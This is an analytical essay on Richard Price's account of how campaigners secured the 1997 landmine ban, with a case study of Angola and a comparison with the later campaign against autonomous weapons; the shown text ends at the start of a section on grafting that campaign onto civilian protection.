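# Richard Price's "Reversing the Gun Sights": the landmine ban as a model for campaigns against autonomous weapons

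## The landmine ban and the question Price asked about it

The Mine Ban Treaty bans antipersonnel landmines. In December 1997, 122 states signed it in Ottawa after five years of campaigning by charities, human rights groups and the Red Cross. In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, the political scientist Richard Price (1998) asked how this had happened. He argued that the campaigners had not only put pressure on governments but also taught them to see their own interests differently, even on a question of national defence. Since 2014, diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, in the same UN forum where the mine talks once stalled. People who want a treaty on these weapons now draw on Price's account and look to the landmine ban for a way to get one.

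### The weapon and the rules of 1980

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that its victim sets off by stepping on it, handling it or catching a tripwire. It holds between 10 and 250 grams of explosive, and half a kilogram of pressure can be enough to detonate it. Anti-vehicle mines are much larger and normally need at least 100 kilograms of pressure, and the 1997 treaty does not ban most of them. These figures come from *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), a guide for non-specialists by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Mines are not aimed, so they can harm civilians as well as soldiers, and they stay live after the fighting stops. When the ICRC published the guide, mines contaminated more than 70 countries, and those from the Second World War still occasionally killed people.

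Before 1997 the main agreement on mines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in Geneva in 1980. The convention itself contains general provisions, such as how a state joins and how the parties add new rules. The bans and restrictions are in attached protocols, one for each type of weapon, and Protocol II covers mines. The parties can negotiate a new protocol when they become concerned about another weapon. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, presents this structure as a way of keeping up with new technology.

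By custom, the parties decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that this requires only that no state formally objects, so a state may let a text through while disliking parts of it. But a single objection can stop a proposal, which Human Rights Watch criticizes in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces the custom to 1980, when the delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. That became a precedent because the convention requires the parties to adopt amendments and new protocols in the same manner as the original. In 1995, UN lawyers advised that the precedent was not binding and that the parties could choose another procedure, but the parties continued to decide by consensus.

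The 1980 rules regulated how armies used mines but did not ban them. They did not cover civil wars, which had made up most wars since 1945. They allowed mines with too little metal for a detector to find, and they did not restrict the trade in mines. Jody Williams, who coordinated the international campaign for a ban, also objected that commanders could decide in the middle of a battle whether the rules applied. In *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, she says that a soldier trying to save his life uses whatever he has.

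Better drafting could have closed some of these gaps, but the ICRC had evidence of a deeper problem. It had asked military experts to examine 26 conflicts since the start of the Second World War. They found that armies had rarely laid mines as law and military doctrine required, and that even well-trained professional forces struggled to do so in combat. If that is right, stricter rules of use would have failed too, and the choice was between accepting mines and banning them.

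### From the review conference to Ottawa

The ICRC pressed for a ban alongside a newer body, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). Six organisations launched the ICBL's joint call in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. They asked for an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of antipersonnel mines, and for more money to clear mines and help victims. Many of their allies were refugee agencies, children's charities and medical groups that had had to rearrange their own programmes around mined land. By late 1997 the ICBL had about a thousand member organisations in sixty countries.

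France formally asked for a review of the CCW in 1993. After two years of expert meetings, the review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995. It agreed a new protocol banning blinding laser weapons, but deadlocked on mines and adjourned. Two further sessions in Geneva produced an amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996. It extended the rules to civil wars, banned antipersonnel mines that detectors cannot find, and required mines outside fenced and guarded areas to destroy or deactivate themselves. It did not ban antipersonnel mines altogether, although more than 40 states already wanted a ban. It also defined them as mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, so a government could argue that a mine built to be set off by people and vehicles alike fell outside the definition.

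As the conference closed, the Canadian delegation announced that Canada would host a meeting of states that favoured a ban. About 50 governments backed the meeting, which ran in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Maslen and Herby, who both worked on the negotiations for the ICRC, record in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that the invitation surprised the governments present. The prevailing view was that the amended protocol was the strictest agreement anyone could get.

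The negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa process, took place outside the CCW and did not follow its custom of deciding by consensus. Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. At meetings in Vienna and Bonn in early 1997, governments discussed how to define a mine and how to verify compliance. Some wanted an inspection system like those in arms control treaties, while others, along with the ICRC, cared more about having a clear rule.

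In Brussels in June, 97 states signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only states that had endorsed the declaration could vote at the final conference in Oslo in September, and a two-thirds majority was enough if they could not reach consensus. Governments that opposed a ban could attend as observers but could not block decisions. The delegates rejected an American request for an exception covering Korea and finished ahead of schedule. They also kept the word "primarily" out of the definition, as Austria had done in its second draft that March.

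The treaty commits its parties never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, to destroy their stocks within four years and to clear mined land within ten. States signed it on 3 and 4 December 1997. The anniversary leaflet of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017) counts 122 signatories on those dates, while Maslen and Herby count 121. The treaty came into force on 1 March 1999.

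### Why weapons policy is a hard case

Price is a constructivist, one of the scholars who hold that what a state wants depends partly on shared ideas about how states ought to behave, and can change when those ideas do. Such an idea is a norm, a shared standard of acceptable conduct for a given kind of actor, here states at war. Price also uses the term, but this definition follows Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which appeared in *International Organization* one issue after his article. Price calls the campaigners transnational civil society, meaning people and organisations outside government who act together across borders to shape public life. Finnemore and Sikkink use "norm entrepreneur" for a person or organisation that works to get a new norm accepted. Price mostly writes "moral entrepreneur", and he includes people whom the campaign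 first had to win over.

In social science, a hard case is one where a theory looks least likely to work, so success there is stronger evidence for the theory. When Price wrote, scholars had already shown campaigners creating new norms, but mostly in fields other than security. Other scholars had studied how ideas shape security policy, but they generally treated states as forming their own interests. Price wanted to combine these two lines of research. Weapons policy is a hard case for campaigners because a government that gets it wrong may lose a war, and because most experts on the subject work for the armed forces. If campaigners could change what governments wanted on weapons, it would be difficult to argue that they could not do so on easier subjects. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviews campaigns from landmines to nuclear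 weapons and says that security was still seen as a hard case until recently.

The more armies valued landmines, the harder it was to persuade them to accept a ban. If they had been about to give up mines anyway, the campaigners' success would be unimpressive.

### Two explanations that leave the campaigners out

Price credits the campaign with four techniques of persuasion and pressure, but they only need explaining if something simpler will not do. He considers two simpler explanations and rejects both. The first comes from realism, the school of thought that starts from the fact that states have no authority above them to protect them. Spelled out for mines, it runs like this:

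1. A government keeps any weapon that adds substantially to its security, whatever campaigners say about it.
2. A government may give up a weapon that adds little, especially if it earns some goodwill by doing so.
3. By the mid-1990s antipersonnel mines added little to the security of the states that supported a ban.

On this view, the treaty recorded a military judgement that governments had reached on their own, and the campaign gave them an occasion to announce it.

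The second explanation treats the treaty as a bargain:

1. States arrive at a negotiation with fixed interests, and talking does not change them.
2. Each state would gain if others gave up their mines, but would lose by giving up its own alone.
3. A treaty lets each state make its sacrifice on condition that the others make theirs.

Here the mines are worth something to the states that give them up, and each state gets something in return.

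Price argues against the bargaining account by pointing to governments that renounced mines on their own before any treaty was likely. Belgium, for instance, outlawed them by statute in March 1995, six months before the review conference opened. A government that saw its mines as something to trade would have kept them until there was somebody to trade with. The chronology supports Price, since a treaty still looked improbable in October 1996. The Oslo conference supports him too, because one would expect bargainers to make large concessions to secure American participation, and the delegates refused to. A defender of the bargaining account could reply that the early movers gained in reputation, but would then have to explain why people had come to admire governments for giving up mines, which is the question Price is trying to answer.

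Realists can accept all of this. A state that gives up a weapon without asking for anything in return may have had no use for it, and Price concedes that several of the ban's leading supporters were not using mines. Realists have some difficulty explaining the timing, because it is not obvious that mines were less useful in 1997 than in 1980, when hardly any government would consider a ban. They can answer that the Cold War had ended in between. Williams herself gives this some weight, saying that as the threat of nuclear war receded, people began to look at how wars had actually been fought.

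So Price's case against realism relies heavily on a different group of supporters. Angola, Cambodia and Croatia all backed the ban, and none of them could take its security for granted. South Africa backed it too, although its forces had laid mines in Angola as recently as 1987, and a South African ambassador, Jakob Selebi, chaired the Oslo conference. If governments support bans only on weapons they do not need, we would not expect these four to have backed this one. South Africa is the weakest example, because its border wars were over by 1997, and Angola looks like the strongest.

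### Angola after it signed

Angola had been at war almost continuously since 1961. Its government declared its support for a total ban in May 1996, at the end of the review conference, then endorsed the Brussels declaration, took part in the Oslo conference and signed the treaty on 4 December 1997. It did this during a lull in the war, after a ceasefire with the rebel movement UNITA in November 1994 and with UN peacekeepers in the country for most of the period. Government troops still used mines during the lull. In September 1996 a mine killed twelve children on their way to school in the town of Cafunfo, where government forces mined the centre every night and did not always clear it completely in the morning.

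Angola's war resumed in 1998, and so did systematic mine-laying. The evidence comes from the Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's yearly report on how states behave under the treaty, whose first edition Human Rights Watch published in 1999. One of its researchers saw new minefields being prepared around Luena in August 1998, eight months after the signing ceremony. Soldiers said they had planted mines under orders. A government minister told the Landmine Monitor that Angola could not ratify Article 1, which contains the ban.

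Angola had signed the treaty but was not yet a party to it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not do anything that would defeat its purpose, and the Landmine Monitor judged that laying new mines violated this obligation.

The government did not deny using mines. In December 1999 the speaker of the national assembly told Human Rights Watch that mines were part of Angola's right to defend itself, and that their use would stop once UNITA was beaten. In July 2000 the assembly approved ratification by 147 votes to one, while mine-laying continued. Events then largely followed the speaker's forecast. The war ended in April 2002. Angola ratified the treaty that July, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Angola* page, and was bound by it from January 2003. Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, a later country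 profile, notes that the government acknowledged using antipersonnel mines until the peace agreement. It mentions only sporadic, unconfirmed reports of new use since then, mostly about criminal groups.

Angola's conduct fits a realist account very well, since the government laid mines while it had an enemy to use them against and gave them up when it did not. Its signature shows that in December 1997 it preferred joining the treaty to staying out, but several motives could explain that preference, including money. When Angola and Zambia agreed in July 1998 to clear their shared border of mines, the announcement mentioned both countries' signatures alongside an appeal to donors. Donors did care about Angola's conduct, and its demining agency later complained that the new mines and the delay in ratifying had made funds extremely hard to raise. On this reading, Angola seems to have signed in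 return for demining aid.

Angola's behaviour also gives Price's argument some support, though less than it needed. At the first meeting of the treaty's parties, in Mozambique in May 1999, the Angolan delegation arrived the day before the meeting closed and tried to avoid discussing its mines. A vice-minister eventually said that Angola remained committed to the treaty's aims but was at war. Officials who saw nothing wrong with mines would have had no reason to make excuses for them. The norm had some influence on what they felt able to say in public, but much less on what the army did.

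A government counts as evidence against realism only if it stops laying mines while it still faces an enemy it might use them on. Signing the ban does not by itself show that Angola, Cambodia or Croatia did so. Price may have a stronger case with the supporters he was readier to concede to realism, those that were not using mines anyway. Realism explains why those governments would give up little under a ban, but not why some of them then spent a year and a half on diplomacy, against American objections, to get everyone else to accept one.

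## How campaigners changed what governments wanted

Price argues that campaigners had taught these governments to want a ban. They made mines a public problem, won over people inside governments, tied the new rule to an older one, and made armies explain in public why they needed the weapon. Governments that accepted the arguments moved first, and many of the rest joined later because so many others already had.

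### Information, good and bad

In the 1980s armies laid mines on a huge scale in Afghanistan and Cambodia, and other governments did almost nothing, so harm alone does not put a weapon on the diplomatic agenda. In *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, Rutherford (2000) argues that charities and campaigners put mines on that agenda. He had testified to the US Senate about mines in 1994, so he is not a neutral observer. He divides the campaigners' work into two levels. At the first, they get governments and the public to think about mines at all. At the second, they change how governments think about mines, so that governments see them less as ordinary equipment and more as a breach of humanitarian law.

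Price's first technique, spreading information, belongs mostly to the first level. During the campaign, the usual estimate of mine casualties rose from 150 a week to 500 a week, or about 26,000 a year. Price says some of the figures in circulation may have been far too high. Rutherford is blunter and gives examples. Estimates of the mines in Afghanistan fell from 35 million to 10 million, and even the lower figure would have required the Soviet army to lay 3,000 a day for nine years. Estimates of the mines Iraq laid around the Gulf War fell from 9 million to 1.7 million after a survey. Journalists and officials repeated these numbers without checking them, and hardly anyone challenged them until a few months before the treaty.

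This is awkward for an account in which campaigners "teach", because a minister who was moved by the figure of 35 million Afghan mines had learned something false. But the worst exaggerations were about the number of mines in the ground. The argument for a ban rested on what mines did to people, and campaigners had better evidence for that. A 1991 study found over 30,000 amputees among Cambodia's 8.5 million inhabitants. Red Cross hospitals used about 103 units of blood for every 100 mine injuries, compared with 45 for every 100 wounded patients overall. Rutherford suspects that survivors' own stories had more influence than any statistic.

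### Friends in government

Public support for a ban did not determine whether a government signed it. In a 1996 Gallup International poll that Rutherford cites, 83 per cent of Russians and 82 per cent of Indians wanted their country to sign, compared with 58 per cent in Japan, the lowest of the 21 countries surveyed. Japan signed, but Russia and India did not. Campaigners also needed to reach policymakers, which is the purpose of Price's second technique, building networks inside governments.

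In Canada, a new Liberal government opened its foreign policy to consultation in 1993, partly because Canadian charities had pressed for it. Its first meetings with Mines Action Canada, a coalition of these groups, produced little agreement. But the meetings continued, and by 1995 coalition members sat on Canada's delegation to the CCW talks. In South Africa, the campaigners and the new ministers had often been comrades in the struggle against apartheid, so the campaigners hardly had to build a network. South Africa announced an immediate national ban in February 1997.

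In the United States, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation worked with Senator Patrick Leahy. Congress stopped exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, the Senate voted 100 to 0 the next year to extend the measure, and in 1994 President Clinton became the first national leader to tell the UN that the world needed a ban. The network then met resistance from the Pentagon, where it had much less influence.

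### Grafting a new norm onto an old one

Grafting, the third technique, means attaching a new norm to one that governments already accept. Campaigners compared mines with chemical weapons and often pointed out that mines had killed and maimed more people than chemical, biological and nuclear weapons combined.

Campaigners could not graft a ban on mines onto the ban on gas just by showing that the two weapons were alike. When they argued that a mine cannot tell a child from a soldier, Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that no shell, bomb or missile can either. He was right, and by that comparison mines belong with artillery, which nobody was proposing to ban. Because mines resemble gas in some ways and shells in others, campaigners had to press one comparison until a government defending mines was arguing against a rule it already followed. They had good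 grounds for doing so, because mines go on causing casualties long after a war, as Sherman himself conceded.

Campaigners also grafted their case onto existing law. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a commander must weigh the military gain expected from an attack against the harm to civilians. A commander laying a mine cannot do this properly, because he does not know who will be there when it explodes.

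Finnemore and Sikkink give an example from another field that clearly separates grafting from resemblance. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice female circumcision, since many societies think well of male circumcision. They did better once they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. The practice and its resemblance to other practices had not changed, but the campaigners had attached it to a different norm.

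They could do this only because a norm against violence towards women already existed. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of books on campaigning, explains that he chose the word "grafting" because "fit" makes the match between a new norm and older ones sound fixed in advance, while "framing" makes it sound as if campaigners could present an issue however they liked. The ban on chemical weapons itself drew on an earlier ban on poison. Price does not think gas is inherently worse than other weapons.

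### Reversing the burden of proof

Before the 1990s, anyone who wanted to ban mines had to make the case for a ban, while armies did not have to show that mines were useful. The fourth technique Price describes is reversing this burden of proof.

The ICRC did this by consulting soldiers. The military study behind its *Anti-Personnel Landmines* covered the conflicts described earlier and concluded that mines had little or no effect on their outcomes. Senior commanders from several countries unanimously endorsed this conclusion at a meeting in Geneva in February 1996. On 3 April the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation sponsored a full-page open letter to Clinton in the *New York Times*. Fifteen retired officers signed it, 14 generals and one admiral according to The Independent. They wrote that mines "are not essential" and asked Clinton to lead the way to a total and permanent ban. The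 signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded American forces in the Gulf War, and, according to Human Rights Watch, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former commander of US troops in Korea.

This evidence may carry limited weight, because the ICRC chose its own experts and officers with other views had not signed the letter. *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997) reported that 24 retired four-star generals wrote to Clinton in July 1997 to argue the other side. The campaigners had fewer generals supporting them, but the count did not decide the question.

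But reversing the burden of proof only means that a weapon's defenders have to argue for it, and by 1997 they were doing so. The 24 generals were defending only mines that destroy themselves, rather than mines in general. Finnemore and Sikkink similarly argue that the United States would not have needed to explain why it kept mines in Korea if it had recognised no norm against them.

The technique carried a risk for the campaigners too. According to Rutherford, the ICBL never denied that mines were useful in some situations, but argued that this limited usefulness could not justify the harm. The governments leading the treaty talks tried to avoid the subject because they feared that a long debate about military usefulness would send the negotiations back to forums that decide by consensus. They still wanted enough support from soldiers to protect a minister who backed the ban.

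### Mines that switch themselves off

The hardest argument for the campaigners to answer concerned the mines that the 24 generals were defending. A letter printed in The New York Times (1998) in May of that year puts the case well. American mines designed since Vietnam destroy or deactivate themselves within four hours or 15 days. The treaty allows anti-tank mines, including those that do not switch themselves off and can kill civilians for decades. If long-lived mines are the problem, a sensible law would sort mines by how long they last rather than by whether a person or a tank sets them off, as the treaty does.

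The facts partly support this. Rutherford, who supported the ban, reports that mines scattered from the air, as many American mines were, were only a small part of the problem on the ground. Why, then, did the campaigners insist on banning them?

A 1996 US Senate speech, reproduced on GovInfo, gives three reasons against "smart" mines. A live smart mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a five-year-old. Aircraft scatter these mines by the tens of thousands and can reseed the same ground many times in one war. And permitting them makes mines in general look legitimate. The first two reasons would support strict limits on where and how armies use smart mines, but only the third calls for an absolute ban, because the campaigners wanted to stigmatise mines. If rich armies may keep an expensive model, poorer ones will ask why they should give up the cheap one, and every government will go back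 to judging its own needs. Leahy said during the Oslo talks that a treaty based on stigmatising a weapon could not have different standards for different nations.

An exception would also have shifted part of the burden of proof back to the critics, who would have had to argue over each new design. They had faced a similar argument in 1997, when the Clinton administration tried to reclassify the antipersonnel mines it packaged with anti-tank mines, calling them submunitions and devices to protect the larger mines from tampering.

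The exception for Korea that delegates in Oslo rejected was one of five demands that the United States made as a take-it-or-leave-it package. The others were a delay before the treaty took effect, a changed definition of an antipersonnel mine, stronger verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. Clinton then declined to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reports that South Korean and American commanders in Seoul welcomed the decision, and that a South Korean official called mines a powerful deterrent that could reduce casualties. The campaigners had decided they would rather go without the United States than weaken the rule. The administration still promised the following May to sign by 2006 if it could develop suitable alternatives, as Leklem (1998) reports in *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First*.

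### From persuasion to emulation

Price thinks that governments came to support the ban through moral persuasion and emulation, and that persuasion mattered more early on and emulation more later. The first governments to renounce mines had nobody to copy. They gave up a weapon that others were keeping, and some of them annoyed an important ally by doing so, which means somebody in those governments had to believe that mines were wrong. Each new supporter then made joining less isolating and refusing more conspicuous. Eventually a government could sign without having any view about mines, simply to avoid standing out.

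Finnemore and Sikkink describe the same shift in general terms. Norm entrepreneurs first persuade a small group of states. Once enough states support the norm, or the most important ones do, others adopt it rapidly in a "norm cascade", often without pressure from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three motives for these later adopters: governments want legitimacy, partly because citizens judge their rulers by what other countries think of them; they want to fit in with other states; and their leaders want to think well of themselves.

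On the evidence they review, the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Their best example is women's suffrage. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from movements at home, and by 1930 they made up about a third of all states. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries where nobody was pressing for it.

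For mines, the counts run as follows. The percentages are rough shares of the 185 states that belonged to the UN at the time.

| Date | States | What the number counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | about 30 | Governments in favour of a total ban | 16% |
| October 1996 | 50 | Governments backing Canada's meeting in Ottawa | 27% |
| May 1997 | 60 | Supporters of a ban, according to Finnemore and Sikkink | 32% |
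| June 1997 | 74 | Supporters of a ban, according to Price | 40% |
| June 1997 | 97 | Governments endorsing the Brussels declaration | 52% |
| September 1997 | 89 | Governments agreeing the treaty text in Oslo | 48% |
| December 1997 | 122 | Governments signing the treaty | 66% |

The growth in support for the landmine ban looks like a cascade. About 30 states joined in the thirteen months up to May 1997, when support reached a third of all states, and about 60 more joined in the next seven months.

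The rows are not strictly comparable, though, because they count different acts, some of which demand less of a government than others. The fall from 97 to 89 need not mean that any government changed sides, since one could endorse a declaration in June without helping to agree a text in September. If the UN vote of December 1996 counts as support, governments reached the threshold months earlier. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that a treaty's entry into force may be a sign that a norm has reached critical mass. For mines that would be March 1999, long after the rush of support.

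Deadlines may also explain part of the acceleration. Governments tend to put off decisions until they face one. The Oslo conference and Axworthy's signing date both fell in the second half of 1997, so many governments would have decided then even if they did not care how many others had joined.

The hypothesis also depends on which states adopt the norm, not just how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, or if it has unusual moral standing. They name France and Britain, which both made mines and came to support the treaty in mid-1997, and South Africa under Nelson Mandela. The United States seems critical too, but the cascade happened without it, and they conclude that a norm needs some critical states but not all of them. That may well be right, but it makes the idea hard to test, because researchers can always decide afterwards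 which states were critical.

### How much one success can show

Price built his account on a campaign that won, so whatever those campaigners did will look like a cause of winning, even if losing campaigns did the same things. In the 2003 review, Price concedes that the complaint about neglecting failures has some merit, but he answers that critics who believe state power always prevails should find the cases that prove it. This is a fair reply to somebody who thinks campaigners never affect security policy, because a single counterexample refutes that. It does not support the more specific claim that these four techniques produced the result, which requires comparison with campaigns that failed.

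The choice of cause may have mattered as much as anything the campaigners did afterwards. Many of the people who organised for women's suffrage also ran a powerful international campaign for temperance, but it never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the difference to the causes themselves, since norms about legal equality and about bodily harm to innocent people seem to spread between countries more easily than others. Rutherford suggests that campaigners against nuclear weapons may have done worse than those against mines because they put forward doctors and lawyers instead of victims. But he also allows that governments may simply care more about keeping nuclear weapons, and he limits his conclusions to weapons of doubtful military value. Mines were a good choice because the injuries were terrible to look at, most victims were civilians, and many armies could manage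 without the weapon.

Price's two routes are also hard to tell apart from outside, because a government that has come to think mines are wrong signs the same treaty as one that is worried about its image. Price notes in the review that even concern for image can have different motives. A state may guard its reputation because losing it would damage its interests, or because it sees itself as a decent member of international society. He attributes Japan's decision on mines to the second motive, though the signature alone could not show this.

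Timing is weak evidence of persuasion, because a government that acts before many others have is unlikely to be following them. Testimony from the people who made the decision is stronger evidence. South Africa's defence minister, Joe Modise, told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support for a ban had greatly influenced his government. This is good evidence that the government was persuaded, but it suggests that the American general helped to convince it that an army could do without mines, which is a military argument rather than a moral one.

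Some governments were also ready to listen. Britain changed sides soon after Labour won the election of May 1997 with a ban in its programme. The new government at first kept the right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, but gave it up after more pressure from British charities and from Diana, Princess of Wales. Voters seem to have been responsible for much of Britain's change of sides. In his review, Price wonders whether the run of left-of-centre governments in the West during the 1990s was just "a happy coincidence" for campaigners. He adds that campaigners sometimes help create their own opportunities, as the Canadian charities did when they pressed for consultation.

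Canada is the most important case, because without Axworthy's invitation there would probably have been no treaty in 1997. Price's broad definition of a moral entrepreneur lets him count Axworthy as a success for the campaign. But if every helpful minister counts as the campaign's achievement, it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that governments acted on their own. Rutherford's history is more useful here. Canadian officials and campaigners began far apart, and the officials moved toward the campaigners' position, so the campaigners did change Canadian policy. They could do so because the government had decided to let them in.

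Rutherford admits that any claim that states signed because of the campaigners' work on the agenda is "hypothetical". He has much better evidence that governments would not have been discussing a ban without the campaigners. The 1997 treaty probably needed both the campaigners and a government like Canada's, and if so, it makes little sense to ask which mattered more. Krause, comparing campaigns on several weapons, lists strategic partnerships among the key ingredients of success and the absence of state engagement among the obstacles.

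## Which parts of the landmine campaign fit autonomous weapons

Many organisers of the campaign against autonomous weapons had worked on the landmine ban, and they reused its methods. Those methods had succeeded against a weapon that had injured civilians for decades and that many armies could manage without. Autonomous weapons had no known victims when the campaign began, and armies expected them to be useful.

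### How the campaign began

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, started calling for an international code of conduct on autonomous weapons in 2007. Two years later he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They tried and failed to interest the large humanitarian organisations.

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why campaigners had taken up landmines and blinding lasers but not depleted uranium or autonomous weapons. She argued that a few well-connected organisations decide which causes the others take seriously. For weapons, these were the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, and both had dismissed killer robots as too close to science fiction. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she added that such organisations judge a cause on both its merits and the people and issues connected to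 it.

In October 2012 Human Rights Watch invited about a dozen activists to a meeting, where they agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Mary Wareham, who became its coordinator, describes the meeting in *Passing the Baton*. Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban that November, and the campaign launched in London in April 2013. Twenty-nine organisations had joined by mid-May, Carpenter writes in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*.

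Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, doubt that Human Rights Watch was leading. Article 36, a small group founded by two veterans of the campaign against cluster bombs, had publicly called for a ban in March 2012. Human Rights Watch had been circulating a memo since the previous October with "no particular urgency", and began serious work only after Article 36's call. They conclude that Human Rights Watch wanted to avoid losing control of the issue. On either account, campaigners took up autonomous weapons because of what other campaigners were doing, whereas the landmine campaign had started with medical and mine-clearing groups that were already dealing with the injured.

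The two campaigns shared many of the same people. Wareham had helped Jody Williams coordinate the landmine campaign, and Williams coined the term "killer robots", according to Wareham. Seven of the eight organisations on the first steering committee had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been. These organisations also brought the landmine campaign's central demand, a ban. Sharkey's committee preferred regulation, but the new campaign asked for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons.

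Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think the organisers chose a ban because it suited their expertise, whereas regulation would have required technical arguments about software and degrees of autonomy. A less cynical explanation is that the organisers had watched rules on the use of mines fail and a ban succeed. Either reason would have led them to ask for a ban without looking closely at how autonomous weapons differed from landmines.

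### Two comparisons with mines

Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, found that the campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons both built broad coalitions, used the press, appealed to the law of war and had access to governments through the UN. But they expected a ban on autonomous weapons to be harder to achieve, because governments did not agree on what such a weapon was, none had hurt anyone, and armies might need them. They thought the last difference was potentially the most important.

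In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer made a more systematic comparison, adding the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. They divided campaign strategies into three kinds and checked which ones each campaign had used. Issue strategies concern how campaigners describe a weapon and which existing norms they attach it to. Actor strategies include recruiting allies, lobbying and shaming governments. Institution strategies concern the choice of forum.

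Governments banned landmines outside the CCW after decades of use, and blinding lasers inside it before armies had deployed them. A strategy that both campaigns used is therefore unlikely to depend on the forum or on whether the weapon had already been used. But the comparison, like Price's study of a single success, is weakened by the lack of a failed campaign. Rosert and Sauer also say they cannot rank the strategies by importance.

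The table sets out the main contrasts between the weapons.

| | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical injury | Lost limbs | Permanent blindness | None in particular |
| Victims when campaigning began | Many, mostly civilians | Hardly any | None documented |
| Legal principle behind a ban | Telling civilians from soldiers | Unnecessary suffering | Disputed |
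| What a ban covers | A recognisable object | Lasers designed to blind | A way of operating many weapons |
| Military value | Limited by the 1990s | Limited | Potentially high |

Rosert and Sauer found that the actor strategies carried over well. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and it was regularly briefing diplomats. They saw the main problem in its issue strategy, which had kept the landmine campaign's argument although the weapon was different. (They also criticised its plans for changing forum, and advised pressing the CCW to take majority votes.)

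Price's second technique, building networks inside governments, depends on actor strategies of this kind. The campaign against autonomous weapons knew how to build such networks but had not found a government to lead as Canada did on landmines. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen count 28 states calling for a ban in November 2018, of which 26 were associated with the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Many of these worried about falling further behind the armies of richer countries. A government that cannot build a weapon has a good reason to want it banned, so its support is weak evidence that campaigners changed its mind.

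### Information without victims

Landmine campaigners could show amputees to the public. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen in 2017 that campaigners against killer robots had no victims to show, because nobody had used the weapons. These campaigners relied instead on predictions by experts. Thousands of people signed an open letter in 2015, and a widely watched film, *Slaughterbots*, imagined what small autonomous drones might do.

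These predictions made the problem look distant. Bode and Huelss, who study how the use of weapons shapes norms, warn that science-fiction imagery draws attention away from the autonomy that armies are already adding to their weapons. The imagery also allowed governments to call the talks premature.

They can no longer easily say this. In August 2026 the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, said in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies were deploying autonomous weapons, and gave Ukraine as an example. The following month Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also cited growing reports of battlefield use.

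But a report that an autonomous weapon was used does not establish that it harmed civilians. Stop Killer Robots cites American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza as cases of serious harm to civilians, but it links that harm to military AI "more broadly", which can include software that suggests targets to people. If a person then approves each strike, the weapon is not autonomous by the campaign's own definition. Such cases are good evidence that AI can make war more dangerous for civilians, but weaker evidence for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

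The campaign has begun to connect the two subjects. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a "pipeline of harm" that starts with collecting people's data without their consent and ends with autonomous weapons. The idea may well be right, but it widens the problem while the campaign needs governments to agree on a narrow definition.

Even if autonomous weapons injure many people, their victims will be hard to count. A surgeon can often recognise a mine injury, but a drone strike causes the same wounds whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The best evidence would usually be in the attacking army's records. Campaigners can now point to battlefield use when critics call autonomous weapons science fiction, but they have no equivalent of the Red Cross hospital data on mine injuries.

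### Grafting onto the protection of civilians

Landmine campaigners argued that mines break two rules of the law of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh harm to civilians against military gain. Campaigners against autonomous weapons argued that these weapons could not make that distinction and lacked the judgement to weigh harm against gain.

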